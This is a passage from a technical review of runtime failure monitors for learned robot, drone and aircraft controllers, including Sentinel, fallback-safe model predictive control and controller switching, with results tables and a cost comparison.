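Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

The model-scope monitor was the most selective of the three, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting only 8% of the correct outputs. The other two each rejected correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones. Combining a weak monitor with a good one mostly adds false alarms.

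The case for combining the model-scope and OOD monitors is stronger on corrupted images. With mild artificial noise, the model-scope monitor caught only 12% of the errors, while the OOD monitor caught all of them. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the two together caught only 29%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

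### Sentinel: erratic actions and lack of progress

Combining monitors works better if each one raises few false alarms and detects failures that the others miss. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor designed on this principle. It has one detector for robots that behave erratically and another for robots that steadily do the wrong thing.

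The first detector uses the fact that the policy plans several actions ahead but carries out only the first few before it plans again. Successive plans therefore overlap. If the robot intends to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later on the right, the plans disagree. A single pair of plans can differ by chance, so the detector samples many plans each time and measures the distance $D$ between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

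$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D\big(\text{plans at step } i,\ \text{plans at step } i+1\big).$$

The monitor compares the plans only where they cover the same moments. Its alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Because the total never falls, an unusually slow but successful run could trigger a false alarm.

The second detector is a *vision-language model*, which accepts images and text. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. In one task, GPT-4o flagged every successful run as a failure when given a single image, but only 9% of them when given the video.

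In that simulated task, two robots close a box, and most failures were erratic. The team also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Task | Measure | Consistency check | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | Failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| | Successes flagged | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Failures caught | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
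| | Successes flagged | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For the box, adding the second detector doubled the false alarms and caught only one more failure in a hundred, so the consistency check alone would have been the better choice. The second detector helped more in simulated tests where the robots mostly failed by stalling or drifting. There the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures and Sentinel, which combines both detectors, caught 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. A designer therefore needs some idea of how the policy will fail before deciding whether to add a second detector.

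The results on the real robot are encouraging but come from very few runs. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%. Agia and colleagues warn that the combination can increase false alarms, and their proven limit on false alarms applies only to the consistency check.

In the box task, Sentinel's consistency check also raised fewer false alarms than detectors that measure familiarity. When the team changed the box's size, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from successful runs flagged all of these successes, while the consistency check flagged 7% of them.

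### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback is safe at that moment. A delivery drone that loses its camera can land, but not safely on a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore change the controller. They build on *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again.

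Their method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a *recovery set*, the states in which the machine can stay safe without the network, such as standing in an empty field.
2. The designer also sets the largest perception error that the controller must tolerate.
3. At each step, the controller computes two plans with the same first action. One pursues the goal. The other uses only reliable sensors and ends in the recovery set.
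4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the latest fallback plan.

Let $R_k$ be all the states the machine could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given every tolerated error and disturbance. Let $X$ be the safe states and $X_R$ the recovery set. The controller may choose only plans that satisfy

$$R_k \subseteq X \ \text{ for } k = 0, \ldots, T, \qquad R_{T+1} \subseteq X_R, \qquad u_0 = u_0^{F},$$

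where $u_0$ and $u_0^F$ are the first actions of the two plans. Since the first action is the same, taking it never puts the fallback out of reach.

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 metres a second, brakes at 2 metres a second squared and plans every 0.1 seconds. It needs 1 metre to stop and covers 0.2 metres before an alarm can take effect. If its estimate of the distance can be wrong by 0.5 metres, it must start slowing when the wall appears to be 1.7 metres away. Tolerating an error of 1 metre would raise this to 2.2 metres. A larger tolerance means fewer alarms, but the robot must drive more cautiously all the time.

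In a simulated flight across a road, a drone slowed down until it found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera failed had to land on the road.

### Reconstruction error with a better threshold

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose fallback was to brake to a stop. Their monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the same kind of score that raised so many false alarms in SelfOracle. They trained the autoencoder and the perception network on clear mornings, then set the threshold from 100 runs in varied weather. They aimed to catch any perception error above 1.3 metres or 7 degrees by the first step on which it occurred.

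In 900 new runs, the share of misses stayed within the limit at every setting. With a limit of 5%, the aircraft almost never stopped unless its perception had failed. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented an aircraft from leaving the runway, so fewer than 20% were false alarms.

Part of this success comes from calibrating on bad weather that included perception failures, whereas SelfOracle's threshold came only from normal driving. The test may also have been easier. In one set of 20 runs, every aircraft without a fallback left the runway after rain began, so an alarm at the first sign of rain would always have been right.

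The limit on misses comes from adapting the conformal method of Luo and colleagues to whole runs, so it too requires examples of failure. A 5% limit requires at least 20 such examples, from runs with the same mix of weather as the new runs. The aircraft can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so even a brief false alarm ends the run.

### Switching between two drone controllers

In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) let a simulated drone switch from its learned controller to a safety controller and back. The learned controller is fast but less reliable in new places. The safety controller plans a whole path through free space and follows it slowly. A monitor encodes the shape of the drone's surroundings and estimates how probable that encoding would be in the training environment. The drone uses the safety controller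 when this probability is too low and returns to the learned controller when it is high enough again.

Each controller made 100 test flights in each of four environments. Tunnels and Chamber come from scans of a real underground course. Each cell gives the success rate and average flight time.

| Environment | Learned controller | Safety controller | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (used in training) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s |
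| Pillars (new) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s |
| Tunnels (used in training) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s |
| Chamber (new) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s |

The combination stayed within two percentage points of the safety controller in every environment, and in the two large ones it took less than 40% of the safety controller's time. Unfamiliarity was therefore a useful signal here, although the team did not count how many of the switches were necessary.

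Replacing a fragile controller can be better than monitoring it and switching. The team also tested a controller that sampled its actions from a simple bell curve instead of a learned distribution. Among the pillars, it succeeded in 93% of flights and took 37 seconds, so it was faster than the combination and about as reliable.

The drone researchers suggest that the combination's few extra failures came from wrong switching decisions or from switching in states that the safety controller couldn't handle. Fallback-safe MPC addresses the second problem by keeping the machine out of such states.

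*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes alarms less disruptive by switching among several learned controllers. The monitor estimates each controller's probability of a safety violation under current conditions, such as the weather. It selects the controller with the lowest probability and uses the slow fail-safe only if none is low enough. If one steering network is unreliable in rain and another isn't, the car can switch networks instead of stopping. Learning these probabilities requires data that includes violations, which the researchers produced in simulated driving.

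### Comparing the costs

| Approach | Data | Computing | Availability | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing detector | 240,000 images labelled by outcome | Hours of calculation beforehand; control rate falls from 33 to 25 steps a second | False alarms slow the aircraft | Simulator |
| Three landing monitors | 6,410 training images, plus position and attitude sensors | Simple checks on each image | Rejects 39% of correct outputs | Single synthetic images |
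| Sentinel | 10 to 50 successful runs per task | Many sampled plans per decision; about 14 seconds per answer from GPT-4o | Flags 13% of successes when closing the box | Simulator and real robot |
| Fallback-safe MPC | 100 runs with known perception errors, plus a model of the machine | Two plans at every step | More cautious driving; no return after an alarm | Simulator |
| Drone switching | Flights in one training environment | Two controllers and a monitor | 51 seconds per flight instead of 38 in the new chamber | Simulator |

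The vision-language model's 14-second delay makes it too slow for emergencies, so Agia and colleagues use it only for failures that develop slowly. They use the consistency check for fast detection.

In this table, only Sentinel's chair-pushing results come from hardware, although Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot in three tasks. Simulators make failure data easy to collect, which favours the methods that need the most of it. Collecting the taxiing detector's examples with a real aircraft would mean letting the aircraft run off the runway many times. Fallback-safe MPC is less demanding, because each calibration run can stop as soon as the perception error exceeds the tolerance. These runs would require a second, accurate measurement of the aircraft's position.
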